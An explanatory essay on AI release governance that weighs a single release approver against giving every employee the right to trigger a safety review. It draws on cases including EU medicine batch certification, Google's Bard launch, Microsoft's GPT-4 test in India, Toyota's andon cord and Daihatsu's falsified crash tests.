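# Letting any single staff member force a safety review before an AI model is released

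## What it means to force a safety review

Before an AI developer releases a new model, someone has to judge whether it is safe enough. Most large developers leave that judgment to an approver, a person or committee that must consent to the release. An employee who doubts the evidence can speak up, but the approver decides whether anyone reviews it again. A developer could instead give staff a trigger right, which lets one person force a review without anyone's permission. The eligible staff, those who hold the right, might be the whole workforce or only people with relevant qualifications. Other industries have given ordinary workers similar powers, such as stop-work authority, a company rule that any worker may halt a job they think unsafe.

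AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out how they decide on releases, including which risks they test for and what they must do before release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve describe safeguards for the models they deploy and some form of accountability. By METR's count, all but three (Cohere, Magic and NVIDIA) also set conditions under which they will not deploy a model.

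### From training to launch

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, begins with a long training run on text and other data. Further training turns it into a usable assistant. The developer saves snapshots along the way, and testing starts before training ends.

Testers look for dangerous capabilities. Nine of the twelve companies define thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the risk of severe harm would call for stronger protection. Typical thresholds concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. A low score means little unless the testers tried hard to get a high one, because a model that has poor tools or is trained to refuse may score well below its real ability. Testers therefore often use a version of the model that does not refuse, and give it software tools. METR found commitments to this kind of effort in only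 seven of the twelve frameworks.

If the model comes near a threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as training it to decline harmful requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. Specialists then test the safeguards by trying to defeat them.

Next, someone has to turn the evidence into a written assessment. Google DeepMind writes its assessment as a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Partnership on AI, in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, advises developers to record the limitations of their tests along with the methods and results. A colleague who reads those limitations may recognise that one is more serious than the writer thought.

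The assessment goes to whoever approves the release. At Cohere, the chief executive delegates the final decision to the chief scientist. At Meta, a leadership team can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. At Amazon, senior leaders decide whether to release the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leaders decide with advice from a Safety Advisory Group. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting this framework.

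Once a model is approved, the developer launches it, usually with a system card, a public account of the model's tests and risks. But the company is often using the model internally well before that. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and its system card followed in April. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that outsiders know far less about how developers decide on internal use than about how they decide on external release. Some frameworks do cover internal use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a Google rule that some "large-scale internal deployments" must also wait for a review of the safety case. A right to force a review "before release" is much less useful if it applies only from the public launch, when thousands of employees may already have been using the model for weeks.

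### Where one person's doubt can enter

Almost every step of testing involves judgment calls that a knowledgeable employee might dispute. For Claude Mythos 5, testers ran some of the biological weapons evaluations on an earlier version of the model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic reports in the June 2026 system card that it did not directly compare that version with the final one, but expected the two to be broadly similar. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic adds that it may skip the most laborious tests for models that do not push the frontier. Both choices may well be sound, but someone who worked on the model might have reason to disagree.

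Some developers seek out what their staff know about a model's risks. NVIDIA interviews its engineering teams to find early warning signs that formal tests miss, and Magic requires its engineers to tell the leadership and the board at once if a model passes certain coding benchmarks. Anthropic circulates its experts' findings for internal comment before a designated officer makes the final decision.

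Doubts are awkward to raise between approval and launch, when nobody is asking for comments any more, the date is set, and a doubt is more disruptive than it would have been a month earlier. But late doubts can be well founded. The Mythos Preview system card reports that Anthropic "discovered oversights late in our evaluation process" that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the written justification for a release should include foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold, and a late doubt is often a claim that one of those conditions has been met.

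### Four powers, and whistleblowing

People use phrases like "anyone can stop it" loosely, and the phrase can cover four quite different powers.

Voicing a concern means telling someone who could act on it. The threshold for doing so can be very low. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* asks staff who are unsure whether something counts as misconduct to "tell us anyway". The person who hears the concern then decides what to do, unless the company has promised a particular response. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to investigate reports that it has broken the policy, but investigating whether colleagues followed the rules is different from reviewing the model again.

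An employee who forces a safety review obliges the company to examine a concern but does not decide the outcome. The reviewers may find no problem, and the approver may accept that finding. Most companies will want triage, a short first check to decide whether a concern gets a full review. If the people doing triage can reject a concern for any reason, the employee can only request a review. A full right to force a review therefore requires narrow grounds for refusal, such as that reviewers have already examined the same point.

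A hold is a pause in the release while a review is under way. Anthropic delayed wide internal use of Mythos Preview until a 24-hour review had assessed whether the model might damage internal systems. Management ordered that hold without being forced to by an employee. A company can attach a hold to every triggered review, let the reviewers decide, or allow no holds, in which case it may release the model before the review ends. Stop-work authority combines the power to force a review with the power to impose a hold, because the worker halts the job and an examination follows.

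A veto is the power to forbid a release. The approver has a veto because the release needs the approver's consent. The right to trigger a review falls short of a veto, but it would come close if an employee could renew the hold indefinitely, because they could then keep a model off the market without persuading anyone that it should be blocked.

Whistleblowing to an outside authority differs from all four because the employee gives information to a regulator or prosecutor, who has powers the employee lacks but may need months to use them. California's Senate Bill 53 forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against covered employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers disclosures to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate.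 Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law does not give employees a way to make anyone re-examine a model before its launch.

### Six questions to ask of any arrangement

Companies describe these powers in very different terms, and an impressive promise can turn out to contain little. Six questions make the arrangements comparable.

1. Who may act? The answer may be everyone on site, a trained group or one named officer. Contractors, who often do testing work, are easy to leave out.
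2. On what grounds? Some rules accept a bare worry. Others ask for evidence, or for a breach of a written policy, which excludes the case where everybody followed the policy and the policy was wrong.
3. What happens by default? If nobody does anything more after the employee has acted, the release either goes ahead or waits.
4. Who decides? It matters whether the person who settles the concern also answers for the launch date.
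5. How fast? A careful answer in three weeks is no use to someone with two days.
6. What protects the person who acted? The danger is retaliation, meaning harm to a person's job, pay, standing or prospects because they raised a concern. Anonymity helps, but reviewers may struggle to put questions to somebody they cannot identify.

The third question probably marks the biggest difference between arrangements. If a release proceeds by default, an approver can dispose of a concern by not getting round to it, whereas a release that waits by default can't go ahead until someone actively clears it.

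### False alarm, miss and silence

A false alarm is a triggered review that finds no problem that justifies delaying or changing the release. It takes up reviewers' time and may delay the release by some days. Many false alarms may also cause review fatigue, in which reviewers become less careful or slower as the number of reviews grows and most turn out to be false alarms.

A miss is an unsafe release that nobody flags or that the review passes. Misses are much harder to count than false alarms. A company knows about a false alarm as soon as the reviewers finish, but it may learn of a miss only when somebody misuses the model months later, or not at all. Managers who judge by the errors they can see will therefore tend to think the right to force a review is too broad. The expected number of each kind of error depends on how common unsafe releases are and how well staff can spot them.

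Silence is a different sort of failure, in which someone sees a problem and does not tell anyone able to act. Unless another person catches the problem, the result is a miss that looks like any other from outside. Better tests are the remedy when nobody noticed the fault, but they may not help when an engineer noticed it and kept quiet, because the next engineer may also keep quiet about what the tests find. Silence can also hide concerns that were mistaken, so a company with few false alarms may have staff with excellent judgment or staff who are afraid to speak up.

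### An engineer two days before launch

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on Thursday. The developer's safety framework calls for extra safeguards if the model solves at least twenty of the forty tasks in a test of cyberattack skills. According to the written assessment, it solved six. On Tuesday, an engineer reading the logs for another reason notices that the model's software tool crashed at the start of seventeen tasks, which the testers had counted as failures.

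The tool crashed in 17 of the 40 tasks, and it is unclear how much this matters. The model solved six of the 23 tasks in which the tool worked. At the same rate, it would solve ten or eleven of all 40, well under the threshold. But the crashes may not have been random, and if the model could have solved all 17 crashed tasks, its score would be 23. Rerunning those tasks would take 36 hours.

With one approver, the engineer writes to the head of testing, who forwards the message to the approver with a note that the effect is probably small. The approver can order the rerun, postpone the launch, or go ahead as planned. Going ahead could be reasonable if, for instance, outside testers had used a working tool on similar tasks and got a low score, which the engineer would have no way of knowing. The launch might also go ahead because the approver spent Wednesday in launch meetings and never opened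 the message. In both cases the model is released on Thursday, and the engineer can't tell why the launch wasn't stopped.

With a trigger right, the engineer files a short form that names the test and the fault. A reviewer spends four hours on triage, confirms the crashes in the logs and starts the rerun. If the engineer files at 10 a.m. on Tuesday, the results arrive at 2 a.m. on Thursday, eight hours before launch. If the engineer spends the day double-checking and files at 6 p.m., the results arrive at launch. If the engineer files any later, the model is released before the results arrive unless a hold delays the launch.

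If the model solves five of the seventeen, its score rises to 11 and the release needs no change. The review was then a false alarm, even though the engineer was right about the broken test. If the model solves fifteen, its score rises to 21, and the approver has to deal with a model over the threshold. The engineer's part is finished by this point, because the decision still belongs to the approver. If the tool fails again in a less visible way, the reviewer may pass a dangerous model, and the use of the trigger right will have ended in a miss.

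In both companies, the engineer could also have closed the logs and said nothing, since the test was someone else's and a senior person had signed it off.

### The case for each design

The argument for a single approver is that one person or committee sees all the evidence, can weigh a doubt about one test against everything else, and is named as responsible for the result. Reviewers' time is limited, and an approver can direct it to the most serious risks instead of whichever concerns come up in launch week. A single approver also makes it harder for a colleague with a weak argument or a grudge to delay everyone else's work.

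Supporters of a right to force a review argue that people who run the tests know things that never make it into the written assessment, and that the approver often has a launch date to meet as well as a risk to judge. The right puts that knowledge in front of a reviewer even if the approver lacks the time or inclination to ask for it. Because the approver keeps the final decision, an employee who turns out to be wrong has caused an unnecessary review and perhaps a delay, but hasn't blocked the release.

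## Releases that depend on one approver: EU medicines, Google's Bard and Microsoft's safety board

### A signature for every batch of medicine

In the European Union, nobody may sell a batch of medicine (the output of one production run) until a Qualified Person has certified it. The law sets out this person's training and duties, and managers cannot overrule a refusal.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires a company to have at least one Qualified Person to get a manufacturing licence, and then to keep one available "permanently and continuously". If its only Qualified Person resigns, the company cannot release anything until it finds another.

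Candidates for the role of Qualified Person need a university degree, usually of at least four years, in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a closely related science. They normally also need two years' experience analysing medicines and testing their quality at a licensed manufacturer. Qualified Persons must have detailed knowledge of the production steps they take responsibility for, according to the consultancy NSF-DBA.

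Their certification is fairly narrow. They confirm that the company made and checked the batch in line with national law and the marketing authorisation. This authorisation is the regulator's permission to sell the medicine, and it specifies what the medicine contains and how the company makes and tests it. Each certification goes into a register that inspectors can consult for at least five years.

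According to PharmTech's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations*, making one person personally responsible gives the authorities someone to turn to quickly when there is a problem with a batch. The authorities can discipline a Qualified Person who neglects the job, and national law may let them suspend that person as soon as proceedings begin. Whether carelessly signing off a batch is also a crime depends on the country.

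The law only partly separates the Qualified Person from the company. Many Qualified Persons are employees, and under the directive a licence holder with the right qualifications may take the role personally. EU manufacturing guidelines do require the heads of production and quality control to be independent of each other, so that the person with output targets does not also run the tests. But most of the Qualified Person's independence comes from the personal duty, because they would risk their profession by signing off a doubtful batch for a manager.

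If the Qualified Person refuses to sign, the batch stays at the factory or in quarantine elsewhere. Managers can investigate the fault and return with better evidence, or destroy the batch. A company with several Qualified Persons could ask another to review it, but that colleague would be signing in their own name. The company could also dismiss the person who refused, but the batch would still need a Qualified Person's signature.

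Even so, Qualified Persons do not witness most of what they vouch for. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the official guidance on certifying batches, lists a few duties they must perform themselves. Others may carry out a further 21, for which the Qualified Person may rely on the company's quality system. According to *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force*, the Qualified Person should have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". If a worker leaves a fault out of the batch record, a careful and honest Qualified Person might still certify a bad batch.

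An AI approver has a harder job than a Qualified Person, who compares a batch with a specification that a regulator has already accepted. No regulator has accepted a specification for a safe AI model, and the tests leave gaps, so there is nearly always a respectable argument for launching. An approver who has to weigh such arguments is easier to pressure than one who can point out that the tablets contain the wrong dose.

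### Google's Bard

Google launched Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, in March 2023. Two reviewers in its Responsible Innovation department, which assessed AI products, had tried to stop the launch. The New York Times reported this the following month, citing insiders. According to *Google employees tried to block ChatGPT rival’s rollout* (2023), a summary of that report, the two warned that Bard was prone to "inaccurate and dangerous statements". Google's chief lawyer had told research and safety executives that AI was now the top priority.

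Jen Gennai, the director who oversaw the two reviewers, edited their risk assessment, and the Times reported that the edited version no longer included the recommendation to wait. Gennai acknowledged making changes but said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks for the company to consider.

Bloomberg published a similar account later that April. According to InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a "Pathological Liar"*, Bloomberg reported that Gennai had overruled an evaluation that found Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. She replied that the decision was not hers alone and that senior leaders from other groups had made it. According to 9to5Google, Bloomberg also reported that Google's ethics staff had been told not to get in the way of generative AI tools. Google responded that it was continuing to invest in the teams that apply its AI principles,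 which does not address what happened to the evaluation.

Gennai's account may be accurate. A director who knows more than the reviewers ought to correct their mistakes, and the published reports do not establish who was right about Bard. Bard carried a warning that it might display inaccurate information, and wrong answers from a chatbot are much smaller harms than those today's safety frameworks address.

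The process was weak because one person controlled both the corrections and the document that went forward. If the recommendation was missing from that document, senior leaders may have approved Bard without knowing that two of the company's own reviewers wanted to wait, though they may have heard it some other way. Google could have removed this doubt by sending senior leaders the original assessment with Gennai's objections attached, which would have taken almost no effort.

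Meredith Whittaker, a former Google manager and the president of the Signal Foundation, went further and argued that ethics work will fail unless it takes precedence over profit and growth, in remarks to Bloomberg that appear in HotHardware's *Google's Bard AI Slammed As A Pathological Liar And Worse Than Useless*. The Bard case does not require that conclusion, because a company can weigh safety against profit and still insist that its reviewers' advice reaches the people making the decision.

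Google has since set out a more formal procedure in Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework. A model that reaches a threshold for dangerous capability may not go on general release until a corporate governance body has found its safety case adequate. Outsiders can check this only if Google publishes the results, and it has not always done so promptly. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, in late March 2025 without a key safety report. Critics said this broke promises the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google published a model card, a short summary of the model's tests and limits, in April.

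### How Microsoft employees send a product for review

Microsoft puts a duty on its staff. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), employees must report an AI system for in-depth review if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities
- risk significant physical or psychological injury
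- restrict or undermine someone's human rights

Microsoft calls these sensitive uses. A specialist team first confirms that the case meets the criteria, then works through the risks with the product's developers and sets requirements for them. Cases with an especially high impact also go to a Sensitive Uses Panel, which draws on researchers, engineers and policy staff.

The workload has grown steadily. Microsoft counted more than 900 submissions since 2019 in its 2024 report and more than 1,900 in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). The 2025 edition gives no total for the year, only the share of cases that involved generative AI (77%). The first and third rows below therefore come from subtracting rounded totals and are approximate.

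| Period | Sensitive-use submissions | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2022 | about 600 | about 13 |
| 2023 | 300 | 25 |
| January 2024 to June 2025 | about 550 | about 31 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | more than 450 | about 38 |

More than 30% of the latest year's cases involved agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Nearly 30% concerned products built for particular customers.

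Microsoft also reviews generative AI products that do not count as sensitive uses. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) reports more than 1,300 of these cases in 2024, and the company received nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026. That is about ten every working day, so review fatigue is a reasonable worry. The 2024 reviews covered every flagship model that Microsoft added to its Azure OpenAI service, according to Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025).

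To cope with the volume, Microsoft now has employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and software then directs them to the relevant requirements. The company has added quality checks on this sorting, which are needed because the people answering may well be the ones who want to launch.

These figures count reviews, not how often a reviewer held a product back. The case studies suggest that reviews usually lead to changes in the product. Before Microsoft launched a voice feature for its Copilot assistant in 2024, its developers went through a sensitive-use review and added a mechanism that blocks any voice too different from the ones offered. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, went through the same process before its release in 2026. It must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the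 original instructions.

Microsoft's arrangement comes closest in this section to a trigger right, because an employee's report can start a review that the product's managers did not request. But these reports are for flagging sensitive uses, and product teams typically submit them early in development. An engineer who finds a broken test two days before launch would be questioning the evidence instead, perhaps for a product that has already been reviewed. That engineer might have to use the whistleblower process, which Microsoft updated in the past year to cover concerns about AI.

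### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI, the supplier of many of the models in Microsoft's products, shared a further check for the most capable models. The two companies agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. A joint Deployment Safety Board was responsible for the review. Microsoft says that the board's processes date to 2021 and that the companies used them for GPT-4.

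In late 2022, people in India began finding a new chatbot in Bing, Microsoft's search engine. It told one user, whom Fortune (2023) identifies as Gupta, that nobody would believe or help them. By late November, according to Futurism, testers were describing problems on Microsoft's own question-and-answer forum. Microsoft launched the chatbot in Western countries more than two months later, and a New York Times journalist soon had a disturbing conversation with it. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He may be right about the lab, but users in India had discovered them months earlier. Microsoft did not at first disclose the Indian tests, which Semafor criticised as a failure of the company's own principle of transparency.

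The dispute since then has been about which model Microsoft was testing and who had approved it. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently resigned from OpenAI, told the New York Times (in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald) that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not released at the time of the test. He said he had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval for the test. He also said the board learned of it from reports of Bing's strange behaviour and then did nothing to stop the wider launch.

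Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, denied this. He said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models, and that a predecessor to the safety board had approved the first product based on GPT-4, in early 2023.

Microsoft later changed its account. According to the Indian outlet Madhyamam, after the New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, Madhyamam wrote. In 2023, the Tribune, citing the Wall Street Journal, had reported that OpenAI warned Microsoft about building an unreleased version of GPT-4 into a chatbot too early.

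The confirmation establishes which model was involved but not whether the safety board had to approve the test, though people who were at OpenAI evidently thought it did. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes the New Yorker's report that Microsoft released the model "without completing a required safety review". An OpenAI employee asked Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board of directors, whether she knew about "the breach" in India. McCauley had just left a meeting with Sam Altman, the chief executive, who had not mentioned it in many hours of briefing. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that the matter was "kind of completely ignored".

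OpenAI's directors may also have been misinformed about what the safety board had approved. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told them in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions", as Fortune (2024) reported. Toner had fallen out with Altman by then, so this is one side's account, but OpenAI could settle how many enhancements were approved by publishing its record of the approvals.

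The chapter on releases in Microsoft's 2026 report describes the company's sensitive-use and generative AI reviews but does not mention the joint board. It also describes releasing products in phases. Microsoft released its own model, MAI-Thinking-1, to selected customers before a public preview in August 2026. Phased release is a sensible way to find problems, but the test in India was also an early phase. If review comes only before the final phase, the first outside users get a model that nobody has cleared.

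### What one approver offers, and what defeats it

The best argument for a single approver is clear responsibility. The EU medicines rules provide this, because anyone can find out who certified a batch. Responsibility was much less clear at Google, where Gennai could say, perhaps correctly, that leaders elsewhere had made the decision. Two companies shared the Deployment Safety Board, and Microsoft could release a model to users whether or not the board had met. A committee can be a good approver, but someone has to be accountable for its decisions and for the models it never gets to review.

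Making one person responsible for approval also shows colleagues whom to pressure. EU medicines law counters that pressure by putting the approver at personal risk if they wrongly approve a release. An AI company can name an approver, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but it cannot create a professional licence or a regulator who can revoke it. It could help by protecting the approver's pay and job if they delay a release, although the approver would still work among colleagues who want to launch.

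Another benefit is consistency, because a team that handles hundreds of sensitive uses a year can treat similar products alike and apply lessons from one to the next. If every employee had a veto, the strictest employee would in effect set the standard. A trigger right would leave the decision with the same reviewers, who would apply the same standards to every concern employees raised, so consistency is hardly an argument against it.

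An approver may not see the full context, because approvers depend on what other people send them. The Qualified Person relies on records that production staff fill in, Google's leaders relied on an assessment that Gennai, a director, had edited, and OpenAI's directors relied on what Altman told them. When all the information goes up one line of management, anyone on that line can shorten or soften it, often with good intentions. Giving every staff member the right to trigger a review creates a second route for that information. At Google, one of the two reviewers could have used it to show the original assessment to someone outside Gennai's department.

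A different remedy is needed when a developer bypasses the approver altogether. Selling an unsigned batch of medicine is illegal, and an inspector can easily find the missing entry in the register. Microsoft's safety board apparently learned of the test in India from reports about Bing's behaviour. A developer could come closer to the medicines rule by having its deployment software block a model from outside users until the approver signs for it electronically. Letting any employee force a review would help here only if an employee knew about the test in time, and the employees who became suspicious worked for OpenAI, while the product was Microsoft's.

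Neither a second route nor a software lock helps when approvers have all the evidence and decide to launch anyway. Google's senior leaders may have been in that position in March 2023. If they already knew that two reviewers wanted to wait, a forced review would have repeated that advice, and they could still have rejected it.

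## Toyota: any assembly worker can call for help and stop the line

Toyota assembly workers call for help by pulling a cord, whereas Microsoft's employees send a product for review by filing a report. A team leader comes over within seconds, and the line stops if they have not solved the problem by the end of the current job. This signalling system, called andon, gives everyone on the line a trigger right combined with an automatic hold. Other organisations have adapted the idea, including Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle.

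### From the pull to the stop

In *The triumph of lean production*, BBC journalist Schifferes (2007) described a worker at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, who pulled the cord because she was unhappy with a seatbelt fitting on a Camry. Five colleagues gathered round, saw what was wrong and fixed it.

A 1992 Toyota booklet, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line*, describes the procedure. A worker pulls the rope or pushes a button, which lights a numbered lamp on a large signboard to show the supervisor where to go. The line keeps moving to the next "fixed position", the point at the end of one complete job, and stops there. Meanwhile, the supervisor hurries to the station and helps correct the problem.

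When a worker pulls the cord, an alarm sounds and a yellow light turns on. The team leader then has perhaps 5 to 30 seconds before the line reaches the fixed position where it would stop (Jeff Liker and David Meier, *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*, summarised in Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory*). In most cases the fault is gone by then, so the leader pulls the cord again, the light returns to green and the line never stops.

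Many people wrongly believe that every pull stops the whole factory, and Toyota's own publicity has encouraged them. Toyota Europe says that after a pull "the entire production stops", and Toyota UK's *Andon* says the signal "automatically halts production". When a reader objected that Toyota's Kentucky plant called it an alert system, the company explained that the line stops only if nobody resolves the issue in time.

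Toyota lists both poor quality and a delay in the work as reasons to pull the cord. Mark Graban, the consultant who writes Lean Blog, found on plant visits that workers may also pull it when they only suspect a problem. They do not need to know the cause. The team leader judges whether the fault is fixed, so the worker has no veto, but the line stops if nobody comes.

Ford seems to have chosen the opposite default, in which the line kept running unless someone separately decided to stop it. A former employee, commenting on Lean Blog's *Toyota Andon Cords and Buttons*, recalled that from 2009 Ford had a white button for calling the team leader and a red one for stopping the line if the leader could not solve the problem. Graban suspected the separate red button would discourage stops, because somebody had to make a second, more conspicuous decision.

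### What a stop costs

Everyone is between jobs when the line reaches the fixed position. Stopping people halfway through a task could cause new mistakes and make it harder to restart the line in sync. The delay also makes workers more willing to pull the cord. According to the Lean Enterprise Institute's *Fixed-Position Stop System*, Toyota developed the arrangement partly because workers were reluctant to use a cord that would stop the entire line at once.

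Buffers limit the damage when the line stops. Liker and Meier describe an assembly line as a series of straight segments joined by U-shaped turns, with a small stock of cars at the turns. If one segment stops, the next can keep working on cars from the buffer. The buffers hold no more than about ten minutes' work in total, so they protect the rest of the plant only from short stops. Even a short stop loses time, because the cars in a segment start moving again one after another, like traffic at a green light.

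Leaving faults in place can be far more expensive than stopping the line. In July 2024, Carlos Tavares, then chief executive of the carmaker Stellantis, told analysts that too many of its American-built vehicles needed repairs after assembly. He said that a bad enough backlog of repairs forces the company to stop the main plant and "clean the mess", according to Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026).

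The expensive part of andon is employing people to answer the calls. Taiichi Ohno, who built much of Toyota's production system, gave them a simple rule, quoted in Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord* as "When it flashes, go." Takehiko Harada, who recorded the rule, warned against giving team leaders routine assembly work when no light was on, because they would then be late for the next call. They should instead use quiet periods to investigate what caused earlier calls.

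Team leaders will appear idle to a manager looking for savings. In 2019 an employee of Hino, a truck maker that Toyota then controlled, wrote in an anonymous review that team leaders at its West Virginia plant were usually filling in for missing workers. This is a single complaint, but it describes the practice Harada warned about.

Liker and Meier advise against installing cords for workers to call for help until production is stable and team leaders are in place, because otherwise the calls overwhelm whoever has to answer them. Graban has seen a hospital send its "stop the line" calls to an email inbox, or to a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by announcing that any employee can trigger a safety review, then assigning triage of the requests to a safety team already busy with the launch.

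### Two thousand pulls a week, and two

Schifferes reported that Georgetown's workers pulled the cord 2,000 times a week. At Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, workers pulled it twice.

The comparison is crude because the article does not give the number of workers or vehicles at each plant, how many pulls were false alarms, or how many stopped the line. Most pulls at Georgetown cannot have stopped the line for long, since a one-minute stop for each would have added up to more than 33 hours a week. Newer figures are hard to find. Graban asked in April 2026 whether anything had changed at Ford, and in August he was still looking for people who could tell him.

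How often workers call for help and how often the line stops are different measures. The Kaizen Institute (2016), drawing on the book *The Machine That Changed the World*, contrasts a General Motors (GM) plant with Toyota's Takaoka plant. At GM, only senior managers could stop the line for anything other than safety, yet it stopped often because machines broke down or materials came late. At Takaoka, every worker could stop the line, but it almost never stopped. Few stops are a good sign if workers are calling for help often, but a manager can learn very little from them otherwise.

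The BBC blamed the near-zero count of pulls at Dearborn on "generations of mistrust between shop-floor workers and managers". Such a count could also mean that a plant has hardly any faults, but nobody seems to believe that Dearborn had about a thousand times fewer than Georgetown.

Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007) includes a fuller explanation that Liker gave Graban. Ford had worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years before the plant opened and had created team leaders to answer the calls. Then its finance department announced that it would compare Dearborn with Kentucky Truck, which built the same trucks without team leaders. Ford would abolish the role if it did not prove its value. The role eventually disappeared. Liker also blames the old relationship between workers and management, including a system that allocated jobs by seniority. He believes the Dearborn approach would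 have worked with more time, but admits he cannot prove it.

The finance department's test was hard to pass because the cost of the team leaders was in the accounts from the first day, while their benefit depended on workers pulling the cord. Workers had little reason to pull it until they trusted the team leaders to help. Reviewers at an AI developer could face the same problem if managers judge them after a year in which few people used their right to trigger a review.

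Workers may also keep quiet even when nobody threatens to retaliate. Graban points out that pulling the rope lights up the worker's station number and brings a supervisor over, while ignoring a fault has no consequences for the worker that day. The consequences come later, usually for someone else. A supervisor's reaction to a false alarm therefore matters a great deal, especially if it is the same worker's second in a row.

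When workers make few calls for help, a plant can look for the reason in the faults that inspectors find at the end of the line. If workers must have seen many of these faults, they are keeping quiet. An AI developer could similarly ask, after each problem with a released model, whether any staff member had noticed it beforehand.

Ford had long owned the equipment. Edwin Norwood's 1931 book *Ford: Men and Methods* describes overhead cords at its River Rouge complex, also in Dearborn, that any worker was allowed and expected to pull. Pulling a cord stopped the conveyor at once and lit a lamp in a control room, which sent a mechanic if the stop lasted more than two minutes. According to Lean Blog, it is plausible but unproven that Toyota got the idea from Ford.

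### What General Motors learned at NUMMI

GM had an unusually good chance to copy Toyota because the two companies jointly ran a plant in California, NUMMI, where GM could send its managers to learn.

Graban was a young engineer at GM's engine plant in Livonia, Michigan, in the mid-1990s. He remembers a machining worker who wanted to stop the line for quality checks, but managers said to "keep the line running". Then a new plant manager, Larry Spiegel, who had trained at NUMMI, told 800 employees that the era of blaming workers was over. Graban writes that within a few years the plant rose from among the very worst to the top quartile. This is one engineer's recollection, and the improvement may have had other causes, but he was there before and after the change.

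By 2007 GM was also spreading a standard manufacturing system across its 178 plants. Gary Cowger, the executive in charge, told Schifferes that 90% of them had adopted it. In 1998 GM had needed 50% more hours than Toyota to make a car, but by 2006 GM averaged 33 hours and Toyota 29. Some of the gain came from severe job cuts. James Womack, an expert on Toyota's methods, thought that GM had caught up in its assembly plants but that Toyota was still ahead on suppliers, product development and "a problem-solving approach to issues".

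GM could therefore order its plants to copy layouts and working methods. The habit of welcoming bad news seems to have spread less easily, and at Livonia a particular manager brought it. Graban thinks such improvements tend to fade when the person behind them moves on. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, said in July 2026 that over forty years he had watched the company fall in and out of love with quality "like four times".

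AI developers can quickly copy one another's wording for a right to trigger a safety review. Whether staff use that right will probably depend on how managers treat the first few people who do.

### Daihatsu's falsified safety tests

Daihatsu, wholly owned by Toyota since 2016, is a cautionary example. The small-car maker falsified safety tests for decades.

A carmaker must show the authorities that a new model meets legal standards. An examiner watches some of the tests, and the company runs others itself and submits the results. In April 2023, after an insider reported the matter to an outside body, Daihatsu admitted that staff had altered cars for side-collision tests. They cut into the back of the door linings so that the plastic would break without leaving sharp edges.

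The Daihatsu Independent Third-Party Committee then found 174 more irregularities. The oldest dated from 1989, and the number rose from 2014. The committee's official summary, *調査報告書（概要版）* (2023), classes 143 as false entries in test reports, 28 as tampering with vehicles or equipment and 3 as manipulation of the underlying data. Daihatsu suspended all shipments, and its Japanese plants closed. Toyota announced in February 2024 that production of some vehicles had resumed.

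Most of the cars were probably safe. According to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023), later checks found one possible breach of the standards, concerning whether people could get out of a car after a side collision. Toyota knew of no accidents connected with it. The engineers who assumed their cars would pass were usually right, but nobody else could have known that from the documents they submitted.

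The Daihatsu Independent Third-Party Committee's full report, *調査報告書* (2023), puts much of the blame on schedules. Daihatsu was proud of developing cars quickly, particularly after the success of its Mira e:S in 2011. Its timetables worked only if every stage went well, and executives believed that only a decision at the very top could change them. Design decisions often came late, which left less time for certification, the last step. Other departments assumed that cars would pass. Crash tests destroy the car, and Daihatsu kept the number of test cars low, so engineers often had only one attempt. For some tests they set off the airbags with a timer because the electronic unit that should have triggered them was not ready.

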